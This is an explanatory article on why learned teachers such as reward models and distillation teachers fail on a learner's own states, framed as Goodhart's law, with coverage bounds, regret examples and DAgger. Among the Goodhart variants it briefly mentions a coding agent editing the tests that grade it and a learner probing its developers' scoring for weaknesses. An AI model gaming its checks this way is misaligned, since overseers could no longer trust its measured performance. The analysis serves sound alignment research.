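# When a learned teacher is accurate only on its training distribution: Goodhart failures in imitation, reward modelling and distillation

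## Why does a teacher's accuracy depend on where it is asked?

A learned teacher is a trained model whose outputs serve as the training signal for another model, the learner. Developers use learned teachers because training involves millions of attempts, more than any group of human experts or raters could judge. A learned teacher tends to be more accurate on situations that resemble its training data than on others. As the learner changes during training, it may come to spend much of its time in those other situations. If training then reinforces whatever the teacher wrongly approves, the outcome looks like a case of Goodhart's law, the maxim that a measure stops being a good measure once people optimise for it.

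A teacher that usually solves a problem from scratch can fail when it has to continue a student's wrong solution. *Recovering Reliable Supervision via Critique-Guided On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes an experiment with two Qwen3 language models, a teacher with 4 billion parameters and a student with 1.7 billion. The researchers picked 85 of the student's wrong solutions to mathematics problems, all on problems that the teacher solved in at least half of its own attempts. They cut each solution at successive points and had the teacher continue from each cut. The teacher reached the right answer 82% of the time when given only the problem, but 29% of the time when continuing from the last cut, about seven-eighths of the way through. From that cut, 35% of its continuations ended in the student's wrong answer, compared with 1% when it was given only the problem. Length alone does not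 explain the drop, because when the teacher continued solutions that the student got right, its accuracy stayed at 93% or above wherever they were cut.

The teacher's parameters were the same at every cut. Only the text in front of it differed.

### Policies, states and coverage

A *state* is the situation in which the learner acts, and a *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. For a self-driving car, the state might be a camera image and the action a turn of the wheel. For a language model, the state is the prompt plus the text written so far (the *prefix*), and the action is the next token, which is a word or part of a word. A *rollout* is one complete run of a policy, such as one full answer.

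A policy's own actions determine which states it meets later. For a model that only writes text, the probability of arriving at a given prefix is the product of the probabilities it assigned to each token in that prefix. Liao, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Turn On-Policy Distillation with Prefix Replay*, give the general rule for an agent that also receives replies from an environment, such as a search engine. Leaving out the prompt, it reads

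$$d^{\,t+1}(h_{t+1}) = d^{\,t}(h_t)\;\pi(a_t \mid h_t)\;\mathcal{E}(o_{t+1} \mid h_t, a_t),$$

where $h_t$ is the history up to step $t$, $\pi$ the policy, $a_t$ its action, and $\mathcal{E}$ the environment that returns the observation $o_{t+1}$. The quantity $d$ is the *state distribution*: how often the policy visits each state. Since $\pi$ enters the product at every step, two policies that differ slightly at each step can have very different state distributions after many.

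*Coverage* is the extent to which the teacher's training data include the states and actions that the learner reaches. *Distribution shift* is a difference between the data that trained a model and the cases on which people use it. Together these terms explain why a teacher has no single error rate. If $e(s)$ is the probability that it gives wrong guidance in state $s$, a learner with policy $\pi$ receives wrong guidance at the rate

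$$\text{error}(\pi) = \sum_s d_\pi(s)\, e(s).$$

The teacher fixes $e$. The learner supplies the weights.

### Three kinds of learned teacher

A model of an expert takes a state and returns an action, or a probability for each possible action. The simplest way to build one is *behaviour cloning*, supervised learning from a fixed set of demonstrations. The demonstrations cover only the states that the expert reached, so if the expert is a competent driver, they include few skids.

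A reward model takes a prompt and a finished answer and returns one number, its estimate of how good the answer is. Developers usually fit it to raters' choices between pairs of answers, then train a language model to write answers that score highly. The number doesn't show what a better answer would contain. The coverage of the reward model's training data depends on which answers the raters compared.

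A larger language model gives far more detail, because at any prefix it returns a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A smaller student can learn to match those probabilities, which is called distillation. In the older form of distillation, the student trains on a fixed collection of texts, often written by the teacher. *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues, 2024) describes an alternative in which the student writes its own text, the teacher computes its next-token probabilities at each position, and training reduces the mismatch between the two models there. "On-policy" means that the prefixes used for training come from the current student.

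On-policy distillation is now a regular stage in training large models. *Trajectory-Refined Distillation* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) lists Qwen3, DeepSeek-V4, MiMo-V2 and GLM-5 among the releases that include it. *MOPD* (2026), a developer's own report, describes distilling several specialist teachers into one student, at a scale of up to 309 billion parameters, and finds that the student matches or exceeds the corresponding teacher on most benchmarks. The method often works, despite the failures described below.

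### KL divergence

To reduce a mismatch one has to measure it, and the usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Write $q(v)$ for the teacher's probability of token $v$ at some prefix and $p(v)$ for the student's. The *forward* KL averages over the teacher's outputs and the *reverse* KL over the student's:

$$D(q \,\|\, p) = \sum_v q(v)\log\frac{q(v)}{p(v)}, \qquad D(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_v p(v)\log\frac{p(v)}{q(v)}.$$

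Both are zero when the distributions agree, and otherwise they can differ a good deal. Take an invented example in which a student has just made a mistake and only two tokens can come next: "Wait", which opens a correction, and "so", which carries on with the error. The teacher gives each 50%. The student gives "Wait" 1% and "so" 99%. With natural logarithms,

$$D(q\,\|\,p) = 0.5\log\tfrac{0.5}{0.01} + 0.5\log\tfrac{0.5}{0.99} \approx 1.96 - 0.34 = 1.61,$$

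$$D(p\,\|\,q) = 0.01\log\tfrac{0.01}{0.5} + 0.99\log\tfrac{0.99}{0.5} \approx -0.04 + 0.68 = 0.64.$$

"Wait" dominates the forward KL but contributes little to the reverse KL, because the student almost never writes it. Jiang and colleagues argue that this happens after a real mistake. Forward KL pushes the student towards a correction it is unlikely to write itself, which can destabilise training, whereas reverse KL concentrates the updates on the failing line of thought. When the student is too small to copy the teacher exactly, forward KL also pushes it to spread its probability over everything the teacher might write. Agarwal and colleagues note that this can produce unnatural text.

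Many implementations of on-policy distillation do not sum over the vocabulary at all. They look only at the token $y$ that the student actually wrote and compute the *teacher advantage*,

$$A = \log q(y) - \log p(y).$$

A positive value makes the token more likely in future and a negative value makes it less likely. The formula has no term for whether the token is correct.

Luo, Li and colleagues (2026) give an example of this in *Condition-Contrastive Extrapolation for On-Policy Distillation of Language Models*. Their problem states that $3^{400}$ leaves remainder 1 on division by 1000 and asks for the last three digits of $3^{12000}$. The student began to write that the order of 3 modulo 1000 (the smallest positive power of 3 that leaves remainder 1) is 400, but the order is 100. Just before the number, the student gave the token "4" a probability of 51.9% and the token "1" a probability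 of 30.3%. The teacher, given the same prefix, gave them 59.7% and 31.1%. The advantage of the wrong token is therefore $\log(0.597/0.519) \approx +0.14$, and training on it strengthens the error. Had the student written "1" instead, the advantage would have been only about $+0.03$. A check of the final answer would have missed this error, because 12,000 is a multiple of both 400 and 100 and the answer would have been the same.

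The advantage also makes the language-model teacher more like a reward model than their outputs suggest. In *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation*, Cui, Yan and colleagues (2026) rearrange the reverse KL to show that minimising it on a given set of prefixes is the same as maximising an average reward, $\log q(y)$, plus a bonus for keeping the student's choices varied. On this view, the teacher grades text it did not write. A teacher that writes good solutions may still grade bad ones poorly, and Cui and colleagues found one that favoured long, repetitive answers of a kind it rarely wrote itself.

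### An untrained learner and an unreliable teacher

Two different things can go wrong when a learner reaches unfamiliar states, and people often run them together.

The student may do badly on some inputs because it was never trained on anything like them. Suppose it has studied only its teacher's clean solutions, and in use it makes an early mistake. It then has to continue from a prefix unlike any in its training data, and it does so badly. The teacher might have handled that prefix well, but the training data included no examples of it doing so. The remedy is to train the student on the teacher's continuations from such prefixes.

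Or the teacher may itself be wrong there, as with the 85 solutions. More lessons then do harm because each one passes on the error.

Liao and colleagues put both into one inequality. Let $d$ be the distribution of states that the student reaches and $\rho$ the distribution of states on which it trains. Let $\ell^*$ be the student's loss against an ideal target and $\ell_T$ its loss against the actual teacher. One would like to reduce the average of $\ell^*$ over $d$, but what training reduces is the average of $\ell_T$ over $\rho$. Adding and subtracting the average of $\ell^*$ over $\rho$ gives

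$$\bigl|\mathbb{E}_d[\ell^*] - \mathbb{E}_\rho[\ell_T]\bigr| \;\le\; \underbrace{\bigl|\mathbb{E}_d[\ell^*] - \mathbb{E}_\rho[\ell^*]\bigr|}_{\text{untrained learner}} \;+\; \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_\rho\bigl[\,|\ell^* - \ell_T|\,\bigr]}_{\text{unreliable teacher}}.$$

Training on the teacher's own texts tends to keep the unreliable-teacher term small but leaves the untrained-learner term large. Training on the student's rollouts sets $\rho = d$, so the untrained-learner term vanishes. The remaining term is the teacher's error averaged over the states the student visits, and nothing in the procedure keeps it small. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) make the same separation in *Meet Students Where They Are*, where student rollouts determine which states receive supervision but do not improve the supervision given there.

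Training on the learner's own states predates language models. DAgger, an imitation-learning algorithm from 2011, has an expert label the states the learner reaches. Song and Zheng (2026), in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models*, say this helps only if the expert can recover from the learner's mistakes. A human driver who takes the wheel of a drifting car can usually do so, but a learned teacher can only if its training happened to give it that ability.

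Some of a teacher's wrong guidance does not depend on the learner's state. The experiment with the 85 solutions also included 65 wrong solutions to problems that the teacher could seldom solve. On these, the teacher's accuracy was 14% when it was given only the problem and 5% at the last cut. It failed mostly because it lacked the ability to solve the problems, and no choice of training states will fix that.

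An invented example shows how much the learner's whereabouts can matter on their own. Suppose a teacher gives wrong guidance in 2% of covered states and 40% of uncovered ones. A learner that spends 5% of its time in uncovered states gets wrong guidance at the rate

$$0.95 \times 2\% + 0.05 \times 40\% = 3.9\%.$$

If training moves the learner until it spends 60% of its time there, the rate becomes

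$$0.40 \times 2\% + 0.60 \times 40\% = 24.8\%.$$

The teacher is the same at the start and the end, and a test on held-out data of the kind that trained it would show a 2% error rate both times. However, the share of wrong guidance that comes from uncovered states rises from about half to nearly all. The example is more favourable than actual training in one respect, because it fixes the 60% by assumption. In actual training, the teacher's signal, including its mistakes, partly determines which states the learner visits.

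It also shows why improving a teacher's accuracy on covered states may help less than one would hope. At the 60% mark, halving the error rate on covered states reduces wrong guidance only from 24.8% to 24.4%, while halving it on uncovered states reduces wrong guidance to 12.8%. *How Should Teachers Be Prepared?* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar effect in a real teacher, though it is milder than in the opening case because the paper did not single out wrong solutions. The teacher scored 57.8% when starting from the bare problem and 53.7% when continuing a student's work. Extra training on solving problems from the start raised the first score to 61.6% but the second only to 54.2%.

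## Is this failure an instance of Goodhart's law?

In the late 1960s the economist Charles Goodhart joined the Bank of England, which wanted to know whether incomes and interest rates could predict how much money people in Britain would hold. In *Whither Now?*, Goodhart (1997) recalls that the relation looked quite stable. The Bank used it to argue for lifting direct controls on lending, because if the relation held, interest rates alone could control the amount of money. The controls ended in 1971. Over the next two years bank lending and broad money, a measure that includes interest-bearing deposits, grew far faster than the relation implied.

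Goodhart attributes much of this to the new rules. Banks were free to compete for deposits and raised the rates they paid, until some borrowers could arguably profit by depositing the money they had borrowed. Narrow money, which was not the Bank's main gauge, kept to its old relation. In other countries too, the measure that broke down worst was almost always the one the central bank had chosen to watch. Goodhart turned this into a joking footnote for a 1975 conference in Australia. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) quotes a wording in which a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control ...".

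In Goodhart's case, the relation changed because banks and borrowers behaved differently under the new policy. A fixed learned teacher does not change, so its failure resembles Goodhart's case less than the name suggests. Whether the law applies depends on which mechanism one means by it.

### Four mechanisms

Manheim and Garrabrant say a Goodhart effect occurs when optimisation makes the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy collapse. They distinguish four variants.

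*Regressional* Goodhart comes from noise. Suppose the proxy is $M = G + \text{noise}$, where $G$ is the goal. Selecting cases with a high $M$ selects partly for high $G$ and partly for high noise, so $G$ tends to fall short of $M$. If the goal and the noise are independent and normal with the same variance, the goal still rises with the score, but a case that scores 4 above average will typically be only 2 above average on the goal.

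In *extremal* Goodhart, selection moves into a region where the old relation between the proxy and the goal no longer holds. The model behind the proxy may be too simple, like a straight line fitted to a short stretch of a curve and extended far beyond it. Or the relation may be different in the new region. For example, a wind gauge can be accurate in ordinary weather but read too low in winds beyond its design limits.

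*Causal* Goodhart happens when someone intervenes on the proxy, or on whatever connects it to the goal, and so breaks the connection. For example, a schoolteacher who alters test scores doesn't increase what the pupils know. *Adversarial* Goodhart involves other agents with goals of their own. British authorities in colonial India are said to have paid a reward for dead cobras, which led people to breed them, though the story may not be true. Goodhart's own case looks like a mixture of both types, since the Bank changed the rules and others responded in their own interest.

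Extremal Goodhart fits a learned teacher best. A reward model may be roughly right only for answers like those the raters compared. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, gives the example of raters who prefer detailed answers because the terse ones leave out important qualifications. The reward model learns to treat length as a sign of quality, and the policy then writes answers longer than anyone needs. A language-model teacher may fail more like the wind gauge. A continuation consistent with the text so far is usually correct if the earlier steps are correct. After a wrong step, a consistent continuation can be incorrect, which may be why the teacher in the experiment with the 85 solutions so often ended at the student's wrong answer.

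*Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of theoretical problems about agents that are part of the world they act on, compares regressional Goodhart to interpolation and extremal Goodhart to extrapolation. Bayesian statistics can correct for noise of a known size. A sharp change outside the observed range is harder to anticipate, because the data may contain no sign of it.

The definition also requires optimisation, and the experiment with the 85 solutions involved none. The researchers chose the prefixes, and no training had led the student to write them. The teacher's accuracy dropped because of distribution shift. This becomes a Goodhart effect only if training on the teacher's signal makes the student more likely to write such prefixes. By the same test, a behaviour-cloned driver who drifts into a skid through small mistakes is not a case of Goodhart's law, because skidding did not score well.

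A learner's search can also cause the other variants. When it picks among many answers by score, it selects for noise (regressional Goodhart), even where the teacher's training data is dense. If it can change the score directly, as a coding agent might by editing the tests that grade it, the failure is causal. Adversarial Goodhart is harder to define. Manheim and Garrabrant include cases in which a regulator ties an agent's incentives to a metric and the agent's own selection then pushes the metric to extremes. Reinforcement learning against a reward model has that form, though the learner needs no aims of its own and no knowledge of how the teacher works. The label is probably more informative when a learner can work out how its developers score it and look for weaknesses. A blog post, *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, objects that "adversarial" is too broad to be very useful, and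 that regressional Goodhart does not seem to be what the original law was about. The second objection has some force here, because independent normal noise alone never makes the goal decline.

### The coverage bound

How wrong can a teacher be on the learner's states if it is accurate on its own? Let $\mu(s)$ be the share of the teacher's training data that falls in state $s$, and let $\varepsilon = \sum_s \mu(s)\,e(s)$ be its average error there. Suppose the learner visits no state more than $C$ times as often as the training data did, so that $d_\pi(s) \le C\mu(s)$ for every $s$. Errors cannot be negative, so replacing $d_\pi(s)$ by $C\mu(s)$ can only increase the sum:

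$$\text{error}(\pi) = \sum_s d_\pi(s)\,e(s) \;\le\; C\sum_s \mu(s)\,e(s) = C\varepsilon.$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $C = 50$, the bound is 0.5, so a teacher that is wrong 1% of the time on its own data may be wrong half the time on the learner's states. At $C = 100$ the bound reaches 1 and is no longer informative. If the learner visits a state that the training data never contained, no finite $C$ exists, so there is no bound.

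The worst case can occur. If the teacher is wrong in every state of a group that makes up 1% of its training data and right everywhere else, a learner that spends half its time in that group gets wrong guidance half the time. A learner whose behaviour shifts in a way unrelated to the teacher's errors would probably not end up there.

Reinforcement learning theorists call the smallest such $C$ a concentrability coefficient. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines it as the largest ratio, over all state-action pairs, of how often a policy visits the pair to how often the pair appears in the data. *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) uses the same inequality for squared errors. A factor of 50 in the mean squared error corresponds to a factor of about 7 in the typical size of an error.

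Which policy's visits go into the ratio matters a good deal. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) describes the choice between covering one target policy, such as the best one, and covering every policy as a central question of the field. For learning from a fixed dataset, *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports that covering the best policy is enough, and that the number of samples needed grows in proportion to that policy's coverage coefficient. If the coefficient is infinite, no algorithm is guaranteed to do better than the policy that collected the data. However, these results concern algorithms designed to exploit such coverage. A learner that simply maximises the teacher's score may end up with a policy far from the best one, and the coverage of that policy then matters instead. Since nobody knows in advance which policy that will be, a guarantee needs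 data that cover every policy the learner might end up with.

This requirement is very hard to meet for text because small differences in the probability of each token multiply. If the learner makes each token in a sequence 1.1 times as likely as the policy that wrote the training data did, the sequence is more than 50 times as likely by the 42nd token and about 13,800 times as likely by the 100th.

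The bound is too pessimistic in one way, because it treats every prefix as unrelated to every other. A reward model that has learned to recognise an arithmetic slip can do so in sentences that were not in its training data. *Sail into the Headwind* (2024) uses a coefficient that allows for this. The coefficient is the largest ratio, across all the reward models that training could produce, of a model's average error on comparisons involving the learner's answers to its root-mean-square error on the data. If every model that fits the data also judges the learner's answers correctly, the coefficient is small even though those exact answers never appeared in the data.

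A short argument in Zhao's book shows that generalisation of this kind always rests on an assumption. If some inputs turn up in use but never in the training data, two possible worlds can agree on all the training data and have opposite correct labels for those inputs. Training produces the same model in both worlds, so the model must be wrong on some of those inputs in at least one of them. Only a further assumption about how the covered and uncovered cases are related can rule out the world where the model is wrong.

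### Small average error, large regret

A developer ultimately cares about *regret*, not the teacher's error rate. Regret is the true reward that the learner loses compared with the best available policy. An invented example shows that a small average error does not guarantee low regret.

A prompt has three possible answers. In the reward model's training data, 50% of the answers are careful and have a true reward of 1, 49.9% are vague and have a true reward of 0.5, and 0.1% repeat a single phrase and have a true reward of 0. The reward model scores the careful and vague answers correctly but gives the repetitive answer a score of 2. Its average error on the data is $0.001 \times 2 = 0.002$. A learner that maximises the score always writes the repetitive answer, so its regret is 1, the worst possible.

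Here the best policy is well covered, with a coefficient of 2, because half of the data are careful answers. That coverage does not help, because the policy the learner reaches has a coefficient of 1,000. For that policy, $C\varepsilon = 1{,}000 \times 0.002 = 2$, exactly the reward model's error on the answer the learner now writes.

Nor would a stricter limit on the average error exclude such cases. However low one sets it, an answer that is rare enough in the data can carry the same large error and stay under the limit. A guarantee returns if every answer has some minimum share $p$ of the data. Let $r$ be the true reward, $\hat r$ the reward model's score, $y^*$ the best answer and $\hat y$ the one with the highest score. Since $\hat r(\hat y) \ge \hat r(y^*)$,

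$$r(y^*) - r(\hat y) \;\le\; \bigl[r(y^*) - \hat r(y^*)\bigr] + \bigl[\hat r(\hat y) - r(\hat y)\bigr] \;\le\; \frac{\varepsilon}{p}.$$

The last step holds because the average error includes the errors on both answers, each with a weight of at least $p$. So a low enough average error ensures a low regret, but how low it must be depends on how rare the rarest answer is. In the example, $p$ is 0.001, so the average error would have to be below 0.001 for the bound to rule out a regret of 1. For answers hundreds of tokens long, $p$ is so small that no developer could reach the accuracy the bound requires.

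### Why optimisation is worse than passive shift

Training against a teacher's score makes answers that the teacher overrates more likely and those it underrates less likely. By contrast, when the inputs change for reasons unrelated to the teacher, its errors on the new cases may go either way. For example, a diagnostic model may become less accurate when a hospital buys a new scanner, but the hospital didn't choose the scanner because the model misreads its images.

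Choosing the answers a teacher scores highest can move a learner outside the region covered by the teacher's training data, even when the teacher's errors are no more favourable there on average. Suppose a learner has 100 equally good candidate answers, of which 90 resemble the training data and ten do not. The teacher's scores have random errors that average zero in both groups, with a standard deviation of 0.1 for the familiar answers and 1 for the unfamiliar ones. A random pick is unfamiliar 10% of the time, but the highest-scoring answer is unfamiliar about 99% of the time, because almost all the large positive errors are in that group. Selecting on noise, which is the regressional mechanism, can therefore move the learner into the region where the extremal mechanism operates.

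The teacher's underestimates also do damage, because they lead the learner to give up good answers. They are harder to notice than overestimates, because an audit of the learner's current output will not include answers it has stopped writing.

The coverage a reward model needs also depends on the path of training. Developers often train a reward model alongside a policy and collect new ratings as the policy changes, so the data come from the states that policy visits. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Duan and colleagues used reward models learned this way to train new policies from random starting points, in small tabular problems and in continuous control. The reward models could fail to train the new policies well even when the original policy had done well. We would expect this if the new policies passed through states that the original one had left behind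 or never reached.

### A reward that is wrong everywhere

A rise and fall in true reward need not come from poor coverage. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) studied learners that maximise a fixed wrong reward in small simulated environments, such as a grid that an agent must cross. They drew pairs of reward functions at random, took one of each pair as the true reward and blended the two in different proportions to make proxies. When they optimised each proxy with increasing pressure, the true reward rose and later fell in 19.3% of the experiments.

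They explain the fall geometrically. The frequencies with which a policy takes each action in each state can be treated as the coordinates of a point. Total reward is a linear function of that point, and the points that policies can reach form a convex solid with flat faces. Training moves the point roughly in the direction that increases the proxy fastest. If the angle between the proxy and the true reward is less than 90 degrees, the true reward also increases at first. When the point hits a face, it has to slide along it in whichever direction still increases the proxy, which may decrease the true reward.

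An invented example with two variables shows how training on a proxy can first raise the true reward and then lower it. An assistant writes $x$ pages, up to three, and checks a share $y$ of its facts. The true reward is $3y - x$, because checking is valuable and extra pages waste the reader's time. The proxy is $x + y$. Both variables start at zero, and training increases them equally until $y$ reaches its limit of 1. At that point the proxy and the true reward are both 2. After that, only $x$ can increase, so training raises it to 3. The proxy rises to 4 and the true reward falls back to 0.

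This proxy misjudges the value of a page by the same amount throughout, so the learner never leaves a region where the proxy was accurate. In the coverage bound, the problem is a large $\varepsilon$, and $C$ can be modest. A developer who suspects poor coverage should collect labels on the states that the learner now reaches, but a careful check of the original data would reveal an error that is the same everywhere.

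Karwowski and colleagues also derive a rule for stopping early. Let $\theta$ be an upper limit on the angle between the proxy reward $R_1$ and the true one. Training stops as soon as

$$\frac{\text{increase in proxy reward}}{\text{distance moved}} < \sin(\theta)\,\lVert R_1 \rVert,$$

where they first remove from $R_1$ any part that makes no difference to the ranking of policies. In the two-dimensional example $\theta$ is about 63 degrees and the right-hand side is about 1.26. On the way to the limit on $y$, the proxy increases by 1.41 per unit of distance, so training continues. Along the edge it increases by only 1, so training stops at the best point on the path.

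The rule is pessimistic, so it can stop training too early. A true reward of $3x - y$ makes the same angle with the proxy, so the rule stops at the same place, where the true reward is 2. Training to the end would have given 8. In the simulations, the rule prevented the fall in every case, but lost on average between 10% and 44% of the reward, depending on the size and type of environment.

The rule also depends on $\theta$, the developer's limit on the angle, being large enough. If the true angle is larger, the policy may in the worst case do as badly as with no rule. Setting $\theta$ is the hard part for a learned teacher, because an estimate from held-out data reflects disagreement only on the states the data covers. That estimate will tend to be too small if the serious errors lie elsewhere.

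### Strong, weak and benign cases

How bad the outcome gets depends on how the proxy's errors are distributed. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) write the proxy as $M = G + \xi$, where $\xi$ is the discrepancy between proxy and goal, and examine the cases with the highest $M$. They call the law weak when further optimisation is useless and strong when it is harmful. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) define these cases formally and add a benign one.

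| Case | Among cases with ever higher proxy scores |
|---|---|
| No Goodhart | Proxy and goal stay correlated, and the expected goal approaches its maximum |
| Benign | The correlation fades to zero, but the expected goal still approaches its maximum |
| Weak | The expected goal stays below some level short of its maximum |
| Strong | The expected goal falls to its minimum |

These definitions are stricter than everyday usage. In the example of the pages and checks, most people would call the fall in true reward from 2 to 0 harmful. By the table's standard the case is only weak, because the minimum true reward is $-3$, for three pages with no checks.

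If the goal and the discrepancy are both normally distributed and the goal varies more, the result is benign, even when the two are correlated. Heavy tails, meaning that extreme discrepancies are relatively common, are more dangerous because a very high score is then more likely to come from a huge error than from an excellent answer. For such cases, El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest keeping at least the top fraction $\sqrt{\rho^{-2}-1}$ of candidates, where $\rho$ is the correlation between proxy and goal over all candidates. With a correlation of 0.99, one can select the top 14%, but selecting the top 1% safely would require 0.99995. By the same formula, a learner that keeps the best of a thousand answers would need about 0.9999995.

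El-Mhamdi and Hoang assume for most of their results that the size of the discrepancy does not depend on the goal. Majka and El-Mhamdi drop that assumption and find that the thickness of the discrepancy's tail does not by itself determine what happens to the goal at high scores. In their heavy-tailed example, large discrepancies occur with low values of the goal, and the expected goal shrinks in proportion to $1/m^{\,b-1}$ as the score threshold $m$ rises, where a larger $b$ means a lighter tail. With $b = 3$, doubling the threshold cuts the expected goal to a quarter. A lighter tail therefore makes the goal decline faster in this example, whereas it has the opposite effect when the discrepancy is independent of the goal.

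A learned teacher could easily meet both conditions. If its errors are small on states its training data covers and large on others, extreme errors are more common than in a normal distribution with the same variance. An answer unlike anything the raters saw may well be a bad one. This argument shows only that the conditions are plausible, and Majka and El-Mhamdi call for measurements of how common heavy tails are in real applications. The shape of the tail also affects how well a KL penalty can restrain the learner.

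### How this differs from overfitting

A model overfits when it fits chance features of its training sample and does worse on new cases from the same distribution. El-Mhamdi and Hoang count this as an instance of Goodhart's law too, because training optimises accuracy on the sample as a proxy for the goal of accuracy on the whole distribution. On that broad reading, a learned teacher introduces two proxies, one in its own training and another when the learner trains on its scores.

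The two failures still need different tests. Zhao writes a model's error in use as its error on the training distribution plus a term for the change of distribution. Held-out data from the training distribution reveal overfitting, which raises the first term, but do not measure the second. More data from that distribution reduce overfitting but do not help with states that never appear in it.

The distinction is less clear for states that are rare but not absent. In the earlier example, the repetitive answer made up 0.1% of the data. A sample of 1,000 answers would miss it about 37% of the time, and a sample of 10,000 almost never, so a larger sample could have corrected the reward model's score. This would be inefficient, because about 999 of every 1,000 new labels would go to answers that the reward model already scores correctly. A developer who labelled the learner's own output instead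 would find the repetitive answer at the first attempt.

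## Why do imitation learners leave the states their teacher showed them?

A learner trained by behaviour cloning leaves the states its teacher showed it because it makes mistakes. One wrong action can put it in a state that no demonstration contains, where it is more likely to act wrongly again. Researchers developed the theory of this problem for robots and video games, long before anyone distilled language models. Most of that theory assumes the expert is right in every state, which may not be true of a learned teacher.

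### How small errors compound

Ross and Bagnell showed in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (2010) that the cost of such mistakes can grow with the square of the task's length. Suppose a task has $T$ steps, each with a cost between 0 and 1, and the expert always takes the same action in the same state. Let $\varepsilon_t$ be the probability that the learner's action at step $t$ differs from the expert's, measured on the states the expert reaches. Behaviour cloning tries to reduce $\varepsilon$, the average of $\varepsilon_t$ over all steps.

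Now let the learner act on its own. Until it first deviates from the expert, it passes through the same states as the expert would have, so the probability that its first deviation comes at step $t$ is at most $\varepsilon_t$. After that, its low error rate on the expert's states guarantees nothing. It may pay the full cost of 1 at step $t$ and at every later step, which makes $T-t+1$ in all. Adding up the possibilities gives

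$$\text{extra cost} \;\le\; \sum_{t=1}^{T} \varepsilon_t\,(T-t+1) \;\le\; T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\varepsilon_t \;=\; \varepsilon T^2.$$

A hypothetical learner that slips with probability 0.01 at each step and never recovers comes close to this worst case. The probability that it has slipped by step $t$ is $1-0.99^t$. Summing over the steps gives an average of about 2.0 bad steps in a 20-step task and 7.2 in a 40-step task. If each slip affected only the step on which it happened, the averages would be 0.2 and 0.4. Doubling the length of the task therefore multiplies the number of bad steps by about 3.7 for the learner that never recovers, compared with 2 for one that recovers immediately.

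Learning to recover can therefore help more than reducing the error rate. Halving the slip rate to 0.005 would still leave about 3.8 bad steps out of 40, while learning to recover after one step would leave 0.4.

### DAgger

More demonstrations of the same kind do not teach recovery, because a good expert rarely gets into trouble. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, proposed an algorithm that collects the missing examples. They called it DAgger, for Dataset Aggregation, and presented it at a conference in 2011. It works as follows:

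1. The expert performs the task, and the learner trains on the recorded states and actions, as in behaviour cloning.
2. The learner performs the task with its current policy. In some versions, the expert still chooses a share of the actions in the early rounds.
3. The expert labels each state along the way with the action it would have taken there.
4. The developer adds these labels to all the earlier data and trains a new policy on the whole collection.
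5. After repeating steps 2 to 4 for a set number of rounds, the developer keeps the policy that does best in validation.

To see what this gains, let $\varepsilon$ now be the learner's error rate on its own states. Let $u$ be the most that one wrong action can cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. Imagine that the learner acts for the first few steps and the expert finishes the task. Moving the handover one step later raises the expected cost by at most $u$ times the probability that the learner errs on that step. Moving it all the way from the start of the task to the end gives

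$$\text{extra cost} \;\le\; u\,\varepsilon\,T.$$

If the expert can undo any slip within a few steps, $u$ is a small constant and the cost grows only in proportion to $T$. In the invented example, $u=1$ gives the figures of 0.2 and 0.4. If nobody can undo a slip, $u$ can be as large as $T$, and the bound is quadratic again.

The argument depends on having a policy that is accurate on the states it reaches itself. Ross and colleagues prove that DAgger finds one after a number of rounds roughly proportional to $uT$. By then, at least one of its policies has an error rate on the states it reaches that is close to the lowest any single policy could achieve on all the collected data.

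Ross, Gordon and Bagnell tested DAgger in Super Tux Kart, a racing game, on a track that floats in space, so a badly steered kart falls off. A human supplied the correct steering. Behaviour cloning didn't improve with more data, because the expert's laps were all very similar and contained few examples of how to recover. With DAgger, the kart almost never fell off after five rounds of about 1,000 labels each, and never after 15 rounds. With SMILe, an earlier method by Ross and Bagnell that blends policies from successive rounds, it still fell about twice per lap after 20 rounds.

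In Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program that could simulate each action's consequences. It always jumped over obstacles from a distance, so the behaviour-cloned policy never learned what to do when Mario was right up against one, and he often got stuck there. DAgger added such positions to the training data. Its policies travelled about 3,000 units per stage, out of a possible 4,200 to 4,300.

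The gain was smaller in a third test, in which the learner read handwritten words one letter at a time, using its prediction of the previous letter to help identify the next. DAgger got 85.5% of letters right, compared with 83.6% for training that always supplied the correct previous letter. A wrong prediction did limited damage because the learner still received the image of the next letter.

All of this assumes that the expert answers correctly wherever the learner asks. The planner nearly met that assumption because it could work out a good action from any position, but people may find this harder. In robotics, a supervisor using DAgger watches the robot and corrects its action in each state without controlling it. *Comparing Human-Centric and Robot-Centric Sampling for Robot Deep Learning from Demonstrations* (2016) found that such corrections can be highly inconsistent, and that with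 flexible models such as deep networks, policies trained on ordinary demonstrations could do as well as those trained on corrections. Some robotics methods avoid the difficulty by letting the human take over when the robot gets into trouble.

A learned teacher that is unreliable in the learner's states also weakens the linear bound, because $u$ depends on how well the expert recovers from someone else's mistake. If a teacher like the one in the experiment with the 85 solutions took over, it wouldn't undo much of the damage.

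### Behaviour cloning with log loss

The quadratic bound became the standard argument for methods such as DAgger. But it holds the error rate fixed as the task gets longer, even though a longer demonstration contains more information about the expert. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) shows that this added information can cancel the extra factor of $T$.

Their result concerns the log loss, the usual training objective for language models. At each step, the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the learner gave to the expert's action. The sum of these losses over a demonstration is minus the logarithm of the probability that the learner gave to the expert's whole sequence of actions, so minimising it fits entire runs instead of separate steps.

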